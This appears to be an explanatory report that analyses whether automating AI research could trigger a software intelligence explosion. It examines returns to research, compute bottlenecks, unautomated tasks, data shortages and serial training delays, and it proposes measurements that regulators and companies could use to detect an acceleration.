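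How much progress AI could make before reaching its limits is very uncertain, but the human brain is one clue. Eth and Davidson estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 calculations between birth and productive adulthood. In early 2025, the largest AI training runs were already using close to 100 times as many. If software could become efficient enough to match the brain, there would be room for between six and seven doublings in efficiency. In the accelerating case above, those doublings would take about 16 months, and progress would by then be about six times as fast as at the start.

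The true limit could be much further away, since nothing suggests that brains are the most efficient learners possible. But estimates of the brain's computing power could also be badly wrong, and a baby's brain starts with the results of evolution, which did much of the work that an AI company has to pay for.

The timing of full automation also matters, because *r* tends to fall as people find the easier improvements. An earlier start leaves more of them for AI to find. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, when governments would also be least prepared for it.

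Governments might also deliberately hold progress close to a steady pace. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell, which kept the spread of the virus near the point between growth and decline. Eth and Davidson suggest that the same could happen with AI if people added barriers when progress seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow. This would require measuring progress quickly enough to react to it.

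### Where the growth model breaks down

If the table's accelerating case continued past the ninth doubling, software would become infinitely good after 19 months. That is impossible, so it is unclear how far to trust the rest of the table.

Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year. Economists haven't tested it on anything close to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so with enough of them it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and even the best researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which extra researchers help less when there are too many for the current state of the technology. This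 version avoids predicting unlimited progress in minutes, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to fit to data.

The equation also treats better AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. An infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably never have invented anything, so at some point quality must matter more than quantity. If a slightly cleverer researcher can solve problems that a thousand ordinary ones can't, improvements in capability would add more to research effort than the equation allows for, and *r* would be higher. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower *r*.

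The length of each development cycle sets a different kind of limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay to a model of the self-improvement loop. In the model, each improvement has a reproduction number, like an infection. If that number is above 1, the improvement leads to more improvement in the next cycle than it contributed itself. With a reproduction number of 2, an initial gain can at most double each cycle, however many researchers work on it. If a cycle takes six months, that gain can grow no more than fourfold in a year. To go faster, a company would have to shorten the cycle.

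For planning, the growth model is therefore most useful for finding out which assumptions lead to acceleration, and perhaps for predicting the first few doublings. Its predictions of later stages deserve very little weight.

### Before AI does all the research

People still do part of the research, so a 1% improvement in software doesn't yet give a company 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain an acceleration anyway, leaving aside the slower loop through the wider economy. They multiply three elasticities:

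- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency improves as research effort grows;
- the effect of AI capabilities on research effort;
- the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They use a value of 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One point is a small step, equal to the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They use the relationship between training compute and scores to calculate an elasticity of about 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capabilities. This means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

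There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining link, the effect of capabilities on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would need to be for the loop to sustain itself. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. A year's progress in algorithms would add seven points, and seven increases of 15% would almost triple research effort. That is roughly the increase needed to keep progress as fast the next year, because ideas are getting harder to find.

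To see how close companies are, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that the older model gave researchers no net help and that the newer one makes them four times as productive, a figure based on a survey of Anthropic staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At this rate, a year's progress in algorithms would less than double research effort, and progress would slow unless the company also added people or chips. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

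Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. Making researchers faster also doesn't raise research output by the same proportion, because experiments need chips as well as people.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year, while the current strength of the loop depends on how much the next point adds. If the first eight points raised productivity by only a quarter, because early agents needed so much supervision, the last eight would have raised it 3.2-fold, or about 16% per point, which is just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

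The threshold is uncertain too. By one cited estimate, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when post-training is included. With everything else unchanged, this would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough to cross it. But OpenAI's rapid increase in computing power for coding agents means that research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. So the calculation is weak evidence that companies are below the threshold, and it can't rule out that one of them has already crossed it.

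This result is compatible with estimates of *r* above 1 because the two describe different stages of automation. The return to research in the three-part condition is *r*. Estimates of *r* describe what would happen after full automation, when 1% better software is assumed to provide 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues study what is happening now. At 9% per point, 1% better software provides a little under 0.6% more research effort. Even if *r* is 1.4, the strength of the loop today would be only about 0.8, and progress would fade without more people or chips. With the same *r*, progress would accelerate once AI did all the work. A company could therefore move from fading to accelerating progress by automating more of its research, with no change in how hard ideas are to find.

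Rapid progress alone wouldn't show that this had happened, since a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. Burtsev finds that improvements passing between companies can sustain an acceleration across the industry even when no company's loop is strong enough to do so alone. A regulator that tested each company separately could therefore find every one below the threshold and miss the acceleration.

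## Could a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

Human and automated researchers both have to run experiments to find out which changes improve an AI model, and experiments need chips. Automating the research adds researchers but no chips, so beyond some point the extra researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to such an explosion. As ideas get harder to find, each advance takes more experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number, however well researchers choose them.

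People in the field take the objection seriously. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees named computing power in 11 of the 16 conversations that discussed what could hold back automated research. Companies are still buying more chips, but a software explosion would by definition happen faster than factories could expand the supply.

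### How far can researchers stand in for chips?

The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Let *K* be experimental compute, *L* research labour and σ (sigma) the elasticity. If both inputs have equal weight, the standard formula is:

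research output = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

If both inputs equal 1 today and labour then grows 100-fold while the supply of chips stays the same, output depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, *s* is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. When σ is 2, *s* is ½ and output is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and output is 10.

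| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, adding researchers can raise output only up to a ceiling. Critics of the explosion argument have borrowed a figure of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap AI research at roughly six times its present pace. Davidson thinks the true elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, because software researchers can do things that factory workers can't, such as running a smaller version of the same experiment or stopping a failing one early. Davidson also thinks differences within that range matter little until labour has grown enormously. But the gap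 is already large after a thousandfold increase in labour, when the formula gives 10 times the present output at the bottom of the range and 32 times at the top.

Even if a shortage of computing power limited AI research to a modest speedup, planning would still be difficult. At six times the present pace, a year would bring six years of progress, at least until ideas became harder to find.

An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling but still makes acceleration harder. Extra labour then counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights the returns to research effort, *r*, have to be above 2 rather than 1. (Eth and Davidson halve their estimate, which has the same effect.) If chips have two-thirds of the weight, roughly their share of research costs, *r* has to be above 3. The central estimates for the three subfields of AI range only from 1.2 to 1.9. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent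 an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that with an elasticity below 1, growth could become explosive only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If computing power can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

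Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database, and pay from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. For the price of computing, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They then fitted a line relating research compute per employee to the ratio of pay to chip prices, and the slope of that line is the elasticity.

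Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58, so labour would replace chips easily and a software explosion would look possible. But this estimate assumes that a unit of computing power is equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. If an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run to be informative, then when that run grows tenfold, every useful experiment needs ten times as much computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of these near-frontier experiments that a company has enough computing power to run.

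Counted this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, and companies have kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that even a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The contrast held in most of the checks. Using only data from DeepMind, which has the best pay data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But calculating the price of computing differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold, so the optimistic result is less robust than it looks.

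The pessimistic result has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but they wanted to measure the effect of changing that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which produces part of the second version's close fit.

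Some evidence still favors the second version. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

A reader of Davidson's post argued that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the elasticity of substitution between them were low, labour should by now be so scarce relative to computing power that more chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies still spend heavily on both. Davidson accepts this as strong evidence against a low elasticity for raw computing power, but it is weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

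So the two sides mostly disagree about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the evidence mixed.

### Improvements that need large training runs

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI would have looked unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes, such as better ways to normalise the signals inside a network, cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested made training about eight times as efficient. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

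Much of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data.

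A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress in two ways, because researchers need large experiments to discover which ideas improve with scale and then large training runs to benefit from them. Measured progress could also be misleading, since a company could report fast algorithmic progress that came entirely from buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger transformers with one further improvement can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

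Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency *A* by training compute *T* to get capabilities *C*. Their alternative is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where "min" means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs *because* computing power was growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for ways to get more out of small runs. This is plausible, but academics with few chips have had that incentive for years, and progress at small scale has still been slower. However, Gundlach and colleagues tested mostly innovations that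 had become standard in large models, so they may have missed some that help only small ones.

The study's largest test models had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by present standards. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that the main result extrapolates the trends about 100,000-fold beyond the experiments. So the study relies on small experiments even though it casts doubt on them. It also leaves out post-training and has no tests of its own on better data.

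### Where the research chips go

Companies' spending shows how much they value experiments. At OpenAI, final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare this with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market listings disclosed their spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated the computing power used for each released model and priced it at typical rental rates. The final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough guess about one video model.

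The remainder includes generating training data and training models that are never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense. These figures are shares of spending rather than of calculations performed, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Still, companies would be unlikely to spend this much on exploration if a few small tests or an argument could replace it. They also couldn't free many chips by cutting back elsewhere in research. Cancelling every final training run in 2024 would have given OpenAI only about a tenth more computing power for everything else. But because exploration uses so much computing power, automated researchers could save a lot of it if they learned more from each experiment.

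### Getting more from the same chips

One reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full run, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed advantage from extrapolation doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

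In 2022, researchers corrected a 2020 rule for how much data to use in training, which had set the amount too low. According to Gundlach and colleagues, following the right rule was worth a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The original rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small, but the analysis behind it also left out some of the parameters and used a poor setting for the start of training. More careful researchers could have avoided the last two mistakes without more chips, and automated researchers might be very careful.

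Experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If this were true of every useful experiment, the number of experiments would grow in step with automated labour, and *r* above 1 would again be enough for acceleration, however low the elasticity. But companies want to improve their newest model, and extra experiments on weaker models help only if the lessons carry over, which returns us to the question of extrapolation.

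Davidson argues from history that they do carry over. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But another reader replied that a single company could have kept its number steady by spending more on experiments as its training runs grew. Davidson isn't confident about the trend within companies. Research staff also grew over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of a shortage.

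*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how well AI models choose experiments. The models worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attempts to manipulate it. Each model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments on a single chip with a limit of 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human result became the standard.

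The best human needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (the 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, the best model would reach the same results on the same chip in a sixteenth of the time it takes now. This is the best evidence so far against the objection that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration, because it measures how much computing power researchers' judgement can replace.

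But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and didn't accelerate. So the models may be getting much quicker at reaching a good result without getting much better at going beyond it. The problems also had fast feedback and fitted on one chip, so we can't tell from them whether a model would choose well when an idea works only at large scale. And the budget left out the computing power used for running the AI researchers, which in a company would need chips that experiments could also use.

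Other tests suggest that a lack of chips isn't always what holds agents back. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent produced whole research papers, and its average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, when it had faster chips. The limit was the agent's ability to design experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern among agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while money spent on human researchers kept producing results. These findings are evidence against an immediate explosion, but they don't make chips less important in the long run, because agents with better judgement will have more good ideas than they have chips to test them.

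The last reply is that some improvements don't need a bigger pretraining run. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. By one estimate, post-training the first models to reason at length improved them as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have, though it also made them cost more to run. Davidson adds that automated researchers need only one route that uses few chips, so the objection holds only if every such route fails.

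But a shortage of computing power can limit post-training too. Reinforcement learning uses many chips because a model has to attempt each task repeatedly, and trying to teach GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Another technique, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In an early case, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's performance with 3% of the computing power. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation is better for reducing the computing power that existing abilities require than for creating new ones. Still, models that need less computing power let a company run more automated researchers.

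Together, the replies make it unlikely that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration in its early stages, but they don't show that software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15%. Planners should worry at least as much about smaller accelerations, which could happen even with a serious shortage of chips.

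If AI progress requires large experiments, a government that can limit access to chips can also limit the pace of progress. But if small experiments are enough, a company could keep accelerating with the chips it already has.

### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then compare what the teams achieve. They propose using AI agents as the labour because using people would be expensive. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

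Agents also make the elasticity easier to estimate, because a company can give a team 100 times as many agents but not 100 times as many people. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell these increases apart, and luck would cause larger differences between teams. With 100 times the labour, output rises 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold, and those differences would be hard to miss.

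The experiment would also have to vary the size of the tests. With the same total computing power, some teams could run a few large tests and others many small ones. The company would then try each team's best ideas in a much larger training run, which only a company with a great many chips could do. If the ideas from small tests worked just as well there, the objection would be much weaker. If they failed, or if the teams running small tests missed the best ideas, more agents alone couldn't keep the acceleration going for long.

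Ordinary records would help in the meantime. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies use software to label each job on their chips by purpose. If they also recorded each job's size relative to their largest training run, researchers could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed one-third with measured figures. Comparing companies would be harder, because they organise their research differently and many stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

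## Could unautomated tasks, scarce data or slow experiments stop it?

A company with plenty of chips could still have to wait for people to do tasks its automated researchers can't, or for training runs to finish. It could also run short of training data. Companies already face all of these limits. People disagree about whether AI progress would ease these limits as quickly as it reached them.

### When people still do part of the work

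Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90% of the work 100 times faster. The AI's part takes under a day, but the remaining 10% still takes people ten days, so the project goes only about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up 99% of the work, the project takes about two days, which is about 50 times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *N* times as fast, then:

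speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If AI automates a share *p* of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the AI gets. The limit is 10 times when 90% of the work is automated and 100 times when 99% is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents and argues that more agents won't help with a novel problem if progress depends on human thinking. More agents would let people take on more routine problems at once.

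The law assumes that every step in research waits for the one before. In real projects steps overlap, because people can look at one experiment while agents run another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) notes, in a discussion of hardware design, that a project's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Human work outside that chain doesn't lengthen the project, but faster agents may not shorten it either if their results were already waiting for a weekly review.

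A better answer to the arithmetic is that the human share won't stay at 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which progress can accelerate even though AI never fully automates research. Each time the human share halves, the ceiling on the speed-up at least doubles, so the ceiling limits progress little if it keeps rising fast enough.

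To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The best models' horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. If people now did 10% of the research, they would do 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, and the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60.

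Part of that trend comes from bigger training runs. Better software alone would double the horizon about every nine months. Even at that pace, Tadepalli calculates a *capability return* of 3.45, meaning that the ceiling doubles 3.45 times each time cumulative research effort doubles. Any return above 1 outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli assumes that doing more of the fast research tasks can partly make up for the slow ones. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law implies, Tadepalli's other numbers would still give a return of about 1.35.

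Efficiency is the tighter limit in this model. An AI system that learns to do more kinds of task doesn't bring any chips with it, so the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. For progress to accelerate, each chip also has to support more and more automated research, and the return on that side is only 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain: the 95% ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of them. So if the model is right, unautomated tasks are less likely to stop the acceleration than slow gains in efficiency. (The model leaves out experimental compute altogether.)

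*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several research sectors. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Whether it will is very uncertain because, as Chan and colleagues admit, there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

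Tadepalli's estimate also assumes that length is what makes a task hard to automate, but some of the most important research work is short. A good researcher can decide in a minute to abandon a project, for example. METR's longest tasks take about 16 hours, so the calculation extends a pattern from hours to months. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

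### Can AI judge what is worth trying?

Decisions like that depend on *research judgement*, a sense of which questions matter, what to try next and when to distrust a result. People in the field often call it taste. It is the most common suggestion for a task that will stay human, because people learn it slowly and a computer can't easily grade it.

The evidence that research judgment will hold back the automation of AI research has weakened. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of its own researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. *TasteVal*, which tests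 how well models choose experiments, provides similar evidence.

These are mostly decisions within a project, where people can find out fairly soon who was right. It may take years to learn whether a whole line of research was worth starting, so there are far fewer examples for training or testing a model on such decisions. A 64% success rate also leaves many cases in which the researchers did at least as well, and a few of those could matter more than all the rest. So AI may take over most research decisions well before it can take over the most important ones.

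If human judgement became the limit, finished experiments would pile up while people decided what to do with them. The human hours behind each adopted improvement would stop falling as the number of experiments kept growing. Anthropic already has some of the records needed to detect this. It sorts its model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time and rates how far AI has automated it. Tadepalli notes, however, that it publishes only the totals. A full list would show whether the same few tasks remained unautomated through several generations of models.

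### What the models learn from

AI progress is fastest where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in a hundred tries. If it makes a million tries and a test picks out the programs that work, it has ten thousand correct solutions to learn from, none written by a person. After training on those, it may succeed once in ten tries and be ready for harder problems. The same method works in mathematics when a computer can check the proofs. In biology the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, and often the only check on a business plan is somebody's opinion.

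Models depend more on human-written text for tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Paying experts to write more also gets harder once models know more than the experts.

Data may also have contributed more to past progress than the growth models assume. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, a Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have practically the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to more training data that is closer to the tasks people test. Companies pay scientists and doctors to write questions and worked answers, and they buy *training environments*, such as a replica of a shopping website where a model can practise a task. In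 2025 two firms that sell such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

If Millidge is right, some of the progress behind the estimates of *r* came from buying human expertise. A million automated researchers couldn't reproduce that progress just by working on algorithms.

Millidge based the argument on experience in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this test. They trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Training was 12 times as efficient with the newest dataset as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest.

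That supports Millidge, at least for pretraining small models. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. Better designs also made very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models can't measure that. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawl, so this source of progress will eventually run out.

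But automated researchers could do much of the work of improving the data, as Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, pointed out. They could work by trial and error: change the filter, train a small model and see whether the model got better. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering is probably a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help build new training environments for post-training. Patel and Han didn't test how far *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate, can replace new human writing in pretraining, and the question remains open. The feedback loop may not depend on the answer for every field, though. A shortage of human data should matter least in areas such as AI research, where an agent can often test an idea by training a small model.

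A shortage of human data would show up early in AI companies' accounts. If payments to human experts rose as fast as spending on chips, while models improved less and less at work that a computer can't check, human data would be limiting progress. If AI systems were supplying the data instead, those payments would shrink relative to the gains. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any figures on what AI companies spend on data, so a regulator would have to ask the companies for them.

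### Steps that can't overlap

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent several weeks on a research programme with limited human help. About 90% of that time was spent training models or waiting in a queue for chips, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about a tenth of it. However, the setup allowed only one job at a time. With more chips and a different workflow, the agent could have run several experiments in parallel.

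Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten each one. A model learns through a long series of small corrections, and each correction starts from the result of the last. If each new model needs three months of research and then a three-month training run, automating all of the research would raise the number of new models from two a year to four, even if the research then took almost no time.

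Ord shows that a minimum time per round rules out infinite progress in finite time but still allows progress to keep speeding up. For example, if every round doubles efficiency, four rounds in a year multiply it by 16. If better models also make each round's gain larger, say 2-fold, then 3-fold, 4-fold and 5-fold, the same four rounds multiply it by 120.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten the rounds. A company can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again, and more efficient training can reach a given level of capability sooner. Nobody knows how much either will shorten them. A company can instead use an efficiency gain to train a better model in the same three months, and competition may push it to do that.

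A related problem is that extra researchers duplicate work and have to wait for one another's results. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time, but that this limit can rise. Trammell calls anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time *parallelization technology*, such as an accurate simulator or software that coordinates a team of agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

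AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than people. A team of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of a thousand contains almost 500,000. A new copy of an agent can start with everything the previous copy knew and read all the experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may learn to make their agents more varied. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but the number of automated researchers is a poor guide to when it would happen.

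Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially in pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the rounds stop getting shorter even as companies automate more of the research, time is probably becoming the limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping and mostly duplicate work. Repeating this with better coordination software would show how fast the maximum useful group size was rising.

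### A spurt that uses up the easy gains

In a growth spurt, AI speeds up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it 1,000 times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50. Training could never become more than twice as efficient this way, even though the first gains might look like the beginning of an explosion.

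Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary spurts are likely. They expect AI to help most where checking a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches. Once it has cleared them, a second robot of the same height is no use. The paper estimates that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but running the agent twice wouldn't double the gain.

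The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by roughly 11%. Many were adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, two contributions by AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method developed by human researchers, saved 21%.

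Newer models can find harder improvements, so these figures are little evidence of what agents can do now. The low-hanging-fruit model predicts that each generation of AI will bring a burst of progress and then stall. For the loop to sustain itself without people, each generation has to improve its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many of the harder improvements there are to find. From outside, a series of bursts could look like smooth progress, because companies release new models so often and human discoveries keep creating easy gains for agents to find.

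To test whether the easy improvements are running out, a company could give each new model code that the previous model had already improved as far as it could, and see whether the gains shrink with each generation. They could shrink even while overall progress still looked fast. A stall can have other causes, though. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested older models, agents typically stopped making progress after about nine hours as they lost track of their earlier work. A fresh agent could continue from there if poor memory was the problem, but would soon get stuck too if the easy gains were gone.

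### Fast in code, slow elsewhere

To keep the loop going, AI systems need to be good at AI research but not at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the *narrow* capabilities that improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones affect whether the loop can sustain an acceleration. AI could get better at coding and mathematics at an increasing rate while its progress in management or medicine stayed slow for lack of data or quick feedback.

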